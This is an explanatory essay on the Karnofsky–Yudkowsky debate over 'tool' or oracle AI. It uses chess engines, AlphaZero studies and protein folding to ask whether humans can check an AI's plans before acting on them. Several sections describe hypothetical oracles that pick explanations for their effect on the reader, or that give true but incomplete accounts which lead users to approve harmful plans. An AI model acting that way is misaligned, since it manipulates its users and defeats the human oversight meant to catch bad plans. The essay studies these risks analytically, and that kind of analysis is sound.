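# Why an oracle AI that explains its plans can be dangerous even when its answers are accurate

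## The proposal: an AI that only shows its plans and its reasons

An oracle AI only answers questions, including by proposing plans. A person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A web map that displays a driving route is an oracle for one narrow kind of question. An agent, such as a self-driving car, carries out the actions it selects. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

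Oracles and agents both rely on an objective, the quantity they use to score possible answers and pick one. A route planner whose objective is travel time, for example, estimates how long each route would take and displays the one with the lowest estimate.

Some people see oracles as a way to use very capable AI without giving it control of anything. The user asks for a plan and a plan explanation, which covers why the plan would work and what would follow from it. If users act only on plans they understand, they shouldn't end up carrying out a bad one.

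On 11 May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a version of this idea in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group (later renamed MIRI) that worked on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute replied on 12 June (both dates are from LessWrong's *Tool AI*).

### The instruction set and the program

Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, called his design a tool and compared its instructions with an agent's. Both first calculate, from an existing body of data, which action would score highest on some parameter. The agent then executes that action. The tool summarises the calculation in a form the user can follow, including what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well.

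*Tools versus agents*, a forum post, applies this to the request "prevent human suffering". Killing everyone would satisfy the request, and so would curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. An agent executes whichever plan scores higher, while a tool first shows the plan to a person, who can refuse it.

Karnofsky had written the design out as a short program a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a major donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began by phone and continued for about six weeks by e-mail. The program works like this:

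1. A function called construct_utility_function turns the user's request into an objective. Karnofsky thought a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants would be enough here.
2. A loop goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each action, prediction_function takes the action and a fixed set of data and returns a predicted outcome.
3. The objective scores that outcome. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the action as the new leader.
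4. When the loop ends, a function called report displays the leading action. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

If A is the list of actions, D the data, f the prediction function and U the objective, the program finds the action a in A that makes U(f(a, D)) largest, and then runs report(a). An agent would run execute(a) instead. Karnofsky thought that only f had to do more than existing people and computers could, and he expected it to come from working out how humans predict things and running the same method on better hardware.

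Karnofsky's model for this kind of AI was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, and it is the user who decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky pointed out that IBM's quiz-playing system Watson could work the same way, by displaying its top candidate answers with a score for each.

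Karnofsky did not want his tool called an "Oracle AI", because he took that phrase to mean either a hostile system in a box or a system with a carefully built desire to be helpful. He complained that *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, assumed the first meaning. That paper reviews ways of controlling an oracle, such as physical confinement and limits on which questions to ask, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In his e-mails to Tallinn, though, Karnofsky had called his own design a form of oracle, and Yudkowsky called it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The definition at the head of this section covers all of these designs, since it depends only on the system's output.

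### Why Karnofsky expected no trickery

A program of this kind does maximise something, since its loop picks the action with the highest score. But Karnofsky argued that the maximising stays inside the calculation. The score belongs to a hypothetical action and does not rise if the user accepts the plan. The display step has separate instructions to show the result clearly. He therefore called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything, and saw no reason for the display to deceive. He did expect mistakes, because the program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

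In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky specified that the program should use a fixed algorithm, with no objective of its own, to "print" its plan and answer questions about the plan's effects. People would examine the output, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, and repeat. They would automate more of the process only after many safe rounds. This is the strongest form of the proposal because it removes the obvious channel for manipulation, since no part of the system scores sentences by their effect on the reader.

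He also answered the objections he had met by then. If a program needed more data, it could print a proposal for collecting it. If developers wanted the program to improve itself, they could run the self-improvement process for a set number of rounds and end with another tool. Another objection was that someone in a race for power would build an agent anyway, and he replied that such a person would also ignore whatever safety theory the institute produced.

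Karnofsky told Tallinn that the tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by other people. Misuse is a serious problem, but the 2012 dispute is about what happens when the user means well.

### Whether answering questions already takes a goal

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) rejected the suggestion that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals. He argued that it needs goals to decide how to think. Very few of the strings of text a machine could output are correct answers to a hard question. A system that reliably finds them must choose what to learn and which lines of thought to pursue, and that is already a powerful search. He argued that people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the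 time does not notice the brain, the watch and the years of learning that made the answer possible.

He also asked whether the oracle considers the consequences of its answers, and whether it weighs them as the questioner would. If it does not, nothing ensures that it will warn the questioner when an answer would lead them to lose something they value.

Karnofsky found the passage on goals vague and thought it missed his point. His tool also includes a powerful search, which is the first of the two instructions. He wanted to know why a tool could not just display the results of a powerful search, as ordinary software does.

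He was right on this narrow point. Good answers require strong selection, but that does not show that the program selects answers based on their effects on the user. The 2008 essay's other question, about consequences, does apply to his design, and his program had no mechanism to address it.

Tallinn worried most about prediction_function, which he called a rug that all the potential issues get swept under. To predict a world full of people and machines, the function would have to be about as capable as the general AI whose safety was in question. He asked Karnofsky to imagine giving it an extremely hard mathematical question, and to name the mechanism that would keep the computation free of harmful side effects. Karnofsky answered that prediction is a calculation like any other, and that people often predict the results of actions without performing them. Neither persuaded the other, and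 Tallinn put the chance that the first general AI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to build an agent at under 10 per cent.

A commenter on Karnofsky's critique noticed that the same function is ambiguous. It could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs the action. Only the second prediction would bring readers' reactions to the output into the score. Karnofsky's program does not specify which prediction it computes.

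Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the program loops over all possible actions, which no real planner can do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Planners use shortcuts, such as estimating the remaining distance to decide which roads to try first, and the faster versions don't guarantee finding the best route. He argued that for general problems, the result would depend on both the objective and which answers the search can easily generate.

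He then objected to the display step. Stated more mathematically, "Describe the consequences to the user" becomes an instruction to model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and pick an explanation on that basis. That is a search over effects on a person's mind, which Karnofsky's design was meant to exclude.

Karnofsky's fixed printing routine is the natural reply to this. Yudkowsky did not call it impossible, but he said that translating a superhuman planner's thoughts for people, without any reasoning about what people understand, would at least be hard. His example was the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could extract a reason for a recommendation from it. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for extracting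 such reasons, and added that programmers had repeatedly built readable displays for calculations that nobody could read in raw form. Neither man had looked into the Netflix case, so it doesn't settle the question, but it shows where they disagreed. Karnofsky was generalising from software whose results people can display well, and Yudkowsky doubted that the pattern extends to general planning.

### True, checkable and safe to act on

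The proposal needs the AI's answers to be true, checkable by the person who asked, and safe to act on. None of these properties guarantees another, though the debate tends to conflate them.

An answer counts as true here if everything it states is technically accurate, regardless of what it omits or what people do after hearing it. For example, a map can give the exact length of a mountain road but omit that the road floods in spring. A driver can confirm the length with the odometer, but the road is still a bad choice in April.

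Whether a person can check an answer depends on the time and tools they have. A claim about the hundred-millionth digit of pi is true or false even if no one present can compute the digit. A checkable claim can also be false, but checking it gives the person a chance to find the error before acting.

Whether an answer is safe depends on its consequences, including what people do in response. A wrong estimate of travel time can be safe, and so can an answer nobody can check, such as a strong chess program's move in a friendly game. An accurate, easily checked recipe for a poison can be dangerous, depending on who receives it.

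Karnofsky's procedure relies on the oracle giving a true account of its plan, the user being able to check that account, and the check exposing anything harmful. The user then acts only on plans that pass. If the account is true but the user can't check it, the user has to trust the plan or discard it. If the account is true and checkable but leaves out the harmful part, the user can check every line and still approve a harmful plan.

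### The objection, premise by premise

Yudkowsky did not number his argument. The list below draws on his reply and on the comments beneath it.

1. Finding a strong plan takes a search too large to run in full, so the plan depends on the search's shortcuts as well as on the objective.
2. The complete reason for such a plan can be too large for a person to read, as with a chess computer's reason for moving a pawn.
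3. A claim can be short enough to read and still be beyond a person's power to confirm, as with the claim that a stretch of DNA will produce a protein that cures cancer.
4. Every action has a vast number of consequences. Any readable explanation omits most of them, and choosing which to include takes knowledge of what the user cares about.
5. If designers respond by building understandability into the objective, the search begins to select answers partly for their effect on the reader.
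6. An accurate answer can lead the person who hears it to do harm, as with a patient who hears a hopeless prognosis and acts on it.
7. Other objectives bring other failures. If the system scores answers by how good the outcome is, a false statement that leads to a high-scoring outcome wins. If it scores them by the user's happiness, an answer that persuades the user to take drugs may win.

Passing plans through a human reader therefore does not by itself make them safe, even when the oracle states nothing false. Yudkowsky presented the failures as examples and said he was not claiming that any particular one was certain. He also allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but he argued that it would not avoid the hard technical work, because somebody would still have to specify what the system selects for.

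The chess and protein premises are only claims that something *can* happen. The argument works only if such cases are common among the plans people would most want from an oracle. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, the Rubik's Cube, shows that an answer can be very hard to find but easy to check. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves to solve, and 15 more to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. Yet anyone can check one of the program's solutions in a minute by making the moves on a cube, though this doesn't confirm that no shorter solution exists. Karnofsky's procedure remains viable for plans to cure diseases or run economies if those plans resemble cube solutions, but not if they resemble the chess computer's pawn move.

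The premise about understandability also applies only to a system that scores its explanations or plans by how people respond to them. It would not apply to a fixed printing routine of the kind Karnofsky described, as long as someone could build one whose output people can follow and the designers did not then adjust the whole system until people liked the output.

### What became of the proposal

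Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this. In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation he then led, he recalled wondering why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about AI. He had guessed that they had strong reasons not to worry, and that the distinction between tools and agents was likely one of them. He changed that view after getting to know researchers in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* lists the importance of AI risk among the subjects on which his opinion had moved "fairly dramatically". He changed his mind about the experts and the size of the risk, but this does not resolve the technical question. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Clearer Thinking, he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

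His forecast has fared worse than his design. In 2012 he wrote that people should, by default, expect general AI to work as a tool. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum question from 2023, compared that forecast with a reply by the essayist Gwern Branwen, who held that AIs limited to pure computation in support of humans would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents. In 2023 the leading systems mostly answered prompts, and there was some support for either side. By 2026 the large AI companies were also selling agents that write and run code and operate other software, often for long stretches without anyone approving each step. This is evidence against his forecast, but it doesn't show that a tool would be unsafe or that nobody could choose to build one.

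In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an oracle called "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations and take no actions in it. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would answer questions from those theories. Both would carry an explicit measure of uncertainty, so the system can give its answers as probabilities instead of presenting guesses as facts. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail on agents that other people build.

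Karnofsky's program ranks actions by how well they satisfy a request, while the Scientist AI ranks theories by how well they account for the evidence. Its designers want to keep any goal concerning the world or the user out of that process. If they succeed, the understandability premise is much weaker. The chess and protein premises still apply, as they would to any other oracle, because they do not depend on the system having goals. For example, a Scientist AI could give a well-calibrated probability of 99 per cent that a molecule is harmless, and the person who asked would still have no way to see why.

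## Why a chess engine's reason is too large to read

Yudkowsky's main example of an unreadable reason was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* he imagined a user who gets a warning from the machine to move a pawn or lose the game, and who asks why. The full answer is a search tree, the branching record of moves and replies that the program examined. The tree contains billions of sequences, and a rule of thumb scores the position at the end of each.

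Chess is a good test case because any player can follow every move in the search tree, and the user and the program are trying to win the same game. If the reason is still unreadable, its size must be the cause.

### Minimax on nine positions

A chess program can't follow most lines of play to checkmate. It stops after a certain number of half-moves (turns by one side) and scores the position it has reached. The scoring rule, called an evaluation function, adds up values for the pieces and for features such as king safety. Programs usually express the result in pawns, so +1 means White is about a pawn better off.

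Minimax search carries these scores back to the present position. A position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's, because Black will choose the move that is worst for White.

If White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops there, the tree has nine leaves. The leaves are the positions where the program applies its scoring rule.

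| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score White can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +3, +2 | +1 |
| B | −2, +6, +4 | −2 |
| C | 0, +9, +1 | 0 |

Move C can lead to the best leaf for White, worth a queen, but Black would never allow it. White should play A, and the value of the tree is +1.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program examines A first and finds that White can count on +1. It then turns to B, where Black's first reply scores −2. Black can therefore hold White to −2 or less after B, which makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies score, so the program skips them. It drops C as soon as it reaches the reply that scores 0, having examined five leaves in total instead of nine. In a deeper tree, the program tracks alpha, the score White can already force, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It abandons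 any position whose value can't fall between them.

The saving depends on luck or good guesses about which moves to examine first. A program that started with B and C, and always tried Black's best reply last, would examine all nine leaves.

Those five leaves are also the shortest complete reason for the answer. Black's three replies to A show that White gets at least +1 by playing A. One reply to each of White's three moves shows that Black can hold White to +1. The reply to A that scores +1 is in both groups of three, so the total is five.

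### From nine positions to billions

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the general count in 1975. If every position has b moves and the search goes d half-moves deep, the full tree has b^d leaves. Even perfect pruning has to examine

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search of 12 half-moves, six for each side, has 35^12 leaves, or about 3.4 × 10^18. Perfect pruning leaves 35^6 + 35^6 − 1, or about 3.7 billion. Someone who read one position a second without sleeping would need about 117 years. Checking only whether the move is best, and not its exact score, would reduce the reading by less than 2 per cent, because the reader must still see that the move survives every defence and that every other move meets a good reply.

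Real searches are less regular than this. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists the refinements that programmers have added to alpha-beta. Some shrink the tree. For example, a program can store the result for a position and reuse it when a different order of moves leads there. Search extensions make some branches longer. Probabilistic cutoffs skip branches that are unlikely to matter, which saves time but no longer guarantees the same answer as searching the full tree.

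Deep Blue used 480 chess chips, spread across 30 linked computers, to examine about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, the average time tournament rules allowed for a move, it could examine 36 billion positions. Reading them at one a second would take more than a thousand years. Yudkowsky was therefore right to say "billions", but he was less accurate in describing the scoring rule as trained on millions of games. The designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, along with terms aimed at known weaknesses of computer play. A chess player could have understood any one of these terms. Deep Blue is thus a purer example of his point, since its reasons were too long to read even though its ideas were largely human.

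Kasparov's games against the machine offer a good counterargument. Schaeffer estimates that a human player examines two positions a second, or 360 in three minutes. At roughly that rate, Kasparov won one of the six games and drew three. A strong player can evidently find moves nearly as good as the machine's using a reason a hundred million times smaller.

People would consult an oracle mainly about questions where their own short reasons give the wrong answer or none. If Deep Blue had advised Kasparov, its advice would have helped him only in positions where his own short reasons favored a different move.

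### What the main line proves

Chess programs display a score and a main line instead of the whole tree. The main line is the sequence in which both sides play the moves that the program rates best. In the small tree, it is A followed by the reply that scores +1.

A main line shows a player what the recommended move is for. The player can also set up the final position and judge whether White stands well there. If White looks lost, the player has a reason to distrust the recommendation.

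However, the main line leads to only one of the 3.7 billion leaves that a complete reason would need. It doesn't show that White is safe if Black plays something else, or that White had nothing better. If the engine displayed move C followed by the reply that scores +9, that line would look far more convincing than the true main line. Readers could spot the problem only by seeing the reply that scores 0, which the display leaves out.

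The player can ask about a gap by entering a different reply for Black, and the program then displays a new line against it. In a line of 12 half-moves, Black has six turns with about 34 alternatives each, so covering each alternative once would take around 204 questions. Each answer is another line with its own gaps. Asking is still useful because a strong player will doubt only a few of the replies, and one answer often settles a doubt. Debate, a procedure in which two AI systems dispute an answer before a weaker judge, also relies on being able to settle a dispute by following one line.

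Even the whole tree would not support the claim that the user will otherwise *lose the game*, because the scores at the leaves are estimates. A search of 12 half-moves shows that good play leads in six moves to positions the scoring rule rates highly. It proves a win or a loss only if the lines that matter end in checkmate.

### Answers that come with a short check

Some answers avoid the problem because they come with a certificate, extra information that makes an answer much easier to confirm than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes only a minute. Similarly, a list of turns that solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier to check than to find.

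Chess has certificates too. Suppose a program finds a checkmate in four moves, and each of White's first three moves leaves Black only two legal replies. The complete proof has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lines, which a club player can check at the board. If Black had 30 replies each time, the proof would have 27,000 lines. Its length depends on how many replies White must answer and has little to do with how hard the winning idea was to find.

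A quiet pawn move is harder to justify than a series of checks because a complete reason has to cover every reply the opponent could make. A check allows only a few replies, while a quiet move allows almost any. Many plans outside chess are like the quiet move because other people can respond to them in many ways.

### Reasons that grandmasters could learn

A reason can also be shortened without turning it into a proof. A chess teacher can tell a pupil that a rook usually belongs behind a passed pawn, without going through a search tree, and the pupil plays better afterwards. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tested whether people can learn from superhuman play in a similar way. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search that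 explores the suggestions.

McGrath and colleagues (2022) gave some reason for optimism in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. But an oracle's user would most need help with the ideas the machine has that people don't.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and humans don't yet know. They first ran 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human positions 7,857, although the two sets were about equally varied as inputs. This weakly suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but it doesn't show what.

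To find particular concepts, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. Write z⁺ₜ for the numbers that a layer of the network computes t half-moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for the numbers at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Among all such lists, it picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which pushes most of them to zero. The weights then describe something that the preferred line has at least as much of as the alternative at every step. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the preferred line must instead have no more of it than the alternative at every step.

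The search used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate concept from this search to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

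Four grandmasters from the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players then tried to learn the remaining concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Each player worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and the method doesn't produce descriptions of them in words.

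| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In a training puzzle, the grandmaster had moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. Because of this, four moves later White can sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had stayed on h7, White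 would be lost after the same sacrifice. A player can state the idea in one sentence, but showing that the sacrifice works takes a great deal of calculation.

Another concept, involving playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first stage but missed a queen manoeuvre in the plan. In a later puzzle the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black had a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line treats the rook as badly placed and keeps pushing the pawn. Schut and colleagues thought that this concept might be inherently difficult and need more examples.

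The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. When they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they compared the results with training on random AlphaZero positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the players may simply have started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who already look for such moves. The scores may instead understate what the players learned. In the 2023 version, they note that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final stage and then chose another.

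A more serious limitation for Karnofsky's proposal is that the study counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. Grandmasters who learned a concept became better at predicting AlphaZero, but not necessarily at catching its mistakes. If AlphaZero overrated some type of sacrifice, the lessons would teach players the same error. The lessons may still help with checking, because a player who knows what a move is for also knows which replies to test first. But someone deciding whether to act on an oracle's plan needs that testing, which the study didn't measure.

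### Exact answers with no known idea

Endgame tablebases list every possible chess position with a small number of pieces and give its result with best play. For some of these positions, people know the exact result but have neither a short proof of it nor an idea that anyone can teach to explain it.

Programmers build a tablebase backwards from all the checkmates. They mark every position where a player can deliver checkmate as a win for that player, then mark every position where all of a player's moves let the opponent win as a loss. They repeat both steps, working back from the positions already marked, until there are no new ones to mark. The remaining positions are draws. This method uses no rules of thumb. Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and some wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence.

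Suppose a user asks why a certain king move wins. The tablebase shows that it leads to a position that is lost for the opponent in, say, 412 moves, while every other move only draws. This is correct, and a computer can confirm every entry by checking it against the entries for positions one move away. But a person would still need to know why the new position is lost. Over long stretches of the longest wins, the pieces seem to move aimlessly, and even a strong player can't say what most of the moves achieve.

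Someone may yet find a teachable idea behind these wins, since nobody has shown that there isn't one. Until then, a player who acts only on plans they understand will throw away a won game. The reasonable course is to trust the tablebase, because the procedure that built it is short, exact and checkable, even though the reader can't understand its individual answers. Mathematicians can trust machine-checked proofs for a similar reason. A general planning oracle that relies on shortcuts and estimates can't be trusted in this way, because its procedure doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

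### When a good display is enough

Karnofsky replied that programmers had repeatedly built readable displays for unreadable calculations, a point that applies to both chess programs and planners. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he granted that the task sounds very hard in the abstract, but he gave Google Maps as an example. He could make no sense of a dump of its calculations, but its route map helps him understand what it predicts and some of the reasoning behind it. He saw no reason why building a display, looking at the results and revising the program should stop working for general AI. He suggested that the institute provide detailed examples of existing algorithms for which this approach had failed.

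Yudkowsky objected to arguing by comparison. He used the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which everyone has a favourite comparison. He said that Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain, and that even the Netflix Prize entry would be much harder to explain than a route. He also mentioned the memory allocations inside an operating system. Each one is understandable, but they happen too fast for a person to follow more than a tiny fraction, and the person would need another program to pick out the significant ones. Deep Blue's tree presents the same problem. A chess player can understand any single position in it, but it is difficult to choose which positions to show.

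Yudkowsky's plans still involved keeping some parts of an AI understandable to its programmers. He expected this to be "a huge headache", possibly 30 per cent of the total, and thought his plans might fail at this point.

Another commenter answered Karnofsky's request for examples with cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Developers in those fields try to establish that the software is safe before they use it. The examples show that people stop relying on trial and revision when a single failure would do too much harm, but they don't show that a readable display for such software is impossible.

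The amount of harm a mistake can do also explains why Google Maps and film recommendations cause so little trouble. A driver finds out within hours whether the predicted travel time was right, and a viewer knows by the end of the evening whether the film was any good. Mistakes do little harm, and people make enough trips and watch enough films to learn how far to trust the software, so they can manage without the full reason for its answers. A driver can confirm from the road signs that a route leads to the right town. The map doesn't prove that the route is the fastest, just as a main line doesn't prove that a chess move is best, but earlier trips give the driver some reason to believe it.

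An interface is enough if it shows a certificate for every claim that could do serious harm if false. It can also be enough without certificates if users can test answers easily, notice errors soon and recover from them, as long as the next question resembles the ones they have tried. Chess programs easily meet this second condition. Players follow recommendations they can't explain because the programs have a long record of winning and a bad move can lose them at most one game.

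A plan that people will carry out only once, with effects that take years to appear, fails the second condition, so it needs a certificate, and there may not be a short one. Karnofsky's cycle of examining, adjusting and repeating would first build up a record on smaller plans. That record would be evidence about the large plan, but its strength depends on whether large plans go wrong in the same ways as small ones. A player who has confirmed a hundred of a chess program's short checkmates still knows little about whether its quiet pawn moves are good.

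## Why a claim about a protein cannot be checked by reading it

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky also gives the example of an oracle that claims a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Unlike Deep Blue's reason for a pawn move, which is too long to read, the oracle's explanation could be short: the sequence makes this protein, the protein folds into this shape, and the shape attaches to something that tumours need. But Yudkowsky argues that people can't verify even the folding step for themselves.

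He wrote this in 2012. AI systems have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, so the example needs updating. It also combines several claims that people check in different ways.

### Five claims in one sentence

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The oracle's sentence therefore makes at least four claims, and anyone who acts on it also relies on a fifth, that nothing else important will go wrong.

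| Claim | How people check it | Rough time | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DNA spells out a certain chain of amino acids | Look up each group of three letters in a standard table | Minutes | Whether cells will make the protein in useful amounts |
| The chain folds into a certain shape | Make the protein and measure its structure | Months to years | Whether the shape does anything useful |
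| The shape does a certain job, such as attaching to tumour cells | Test it on molecules and cells in a laboratory | Weeks to months | Whether it works inside a body |
| The protein cures patients | Run animal studies, then trials in people | Often ten years or more | Rare and late harms, and effects outside the trial |
| Nothing else important goes wrong | Keep watching after approval | Decades | Anything nobody thinks to look for |

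Only the first claim can be checked by reading. A sequence of 300 letters encodes 100 amino acids, and a patient person could translate it by hand.

The second claim takes far more work to check. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) write in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that determining the structure of a single protein takes months to years. By then, laboratories had measured around 100,000 structures, while biologists knew billions of sequences. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, a laboratory has to make enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and the project can fail at any stage. Only 35 per cent of human proteins matched an entry in the public archive of measured structures, and many of those entries covered just a fragment.

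In 2012, people could confirm a protein's fold with a laboratory, about a year of work and some luck. They couldn't do it by thinking about the sequence, which is how the reader of a plan's explanation would have to check it. Confirming the fold also wouldn't have shown that the plan's later claims were true, since a protein can fold exactly as predicted and still do nothing for a patient.

### Why thinking about the sequence doesn't help

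As a rough rule, a protein settles into the shape with the lowest energy. Confirming a fold by reasoning would require showing that every other shape has a higher energy.

Ken Dill's HP model, from 1985, reduces protein folding to a puzzle. It has only two kinds of amino acid: H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid at its own point, and never crosses itself. The best fold is the one with the most pairs of H that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain.

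The chain H-P-P-H on a flat grid has five possible shapes, not counting rotations and mirror images. Only the U-shape brings the two Hs together, so the best score is 1, and anyone can confirm this by drawing all five. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10^40 shapes, which is too many to check this way.

In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a given chain can reach a score of at least k is NP-complete on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. If a chain can reach that score, a fold that does so is a certificate, because a reader can confirm it by counting pairs. But nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every chain. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have resisted fast solution for decades.

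The certificate shows that a fold can reach the score, but not that no other fold does better. The oracle's user needs to know both, because the oracle's statement about its protein rules out all the other shapes. Computer scientists know of no short certificate for the second claim that works for every chain, and most doubt that one exists. Similarly, a solution to a Rubik's Cube shows that the cube can be solved in that many moves, but not that no shorter solution exists.

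These theorems show that some chains are hard in a simplified model, but the chains found in nature may not be among them. Many natural proteins fold within seconds, so they don't try every shape, and evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. An oracle that designs a new protein could also pick one whose fold is easy to predict. In addition, some real proteins stay in a shape that is hard to leave, even though another shape has lower energy. The success of a program that is right about most of the proteins people care about therefore doesn't contradict the theorems.

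### What AlphaFold changed

By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers were turning to statistics because calculations from physics alone kept falling short. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as a species evolves, even when they are far apart along the chain. Comparing versions of a protein from many species therefore gives clues about its shape. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts where a protein's atoms will be from its sequence and related sequences.

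Its main test was CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, Jumper and colleagues' system had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the main chain, against 2.8 for the next best entry. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to judge the contest, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). On 3,144 other recently measured chains, the system's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

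AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested both the predictions and the scores against X-ray measurements of protein crystals.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
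| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The confidence score helps readers decide which parts to doubt. But even among the amino acids with the highest confidence scores, one in ten is off by more than the width of an atom. By comparison, two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by a median of only 0.3 ångströms.

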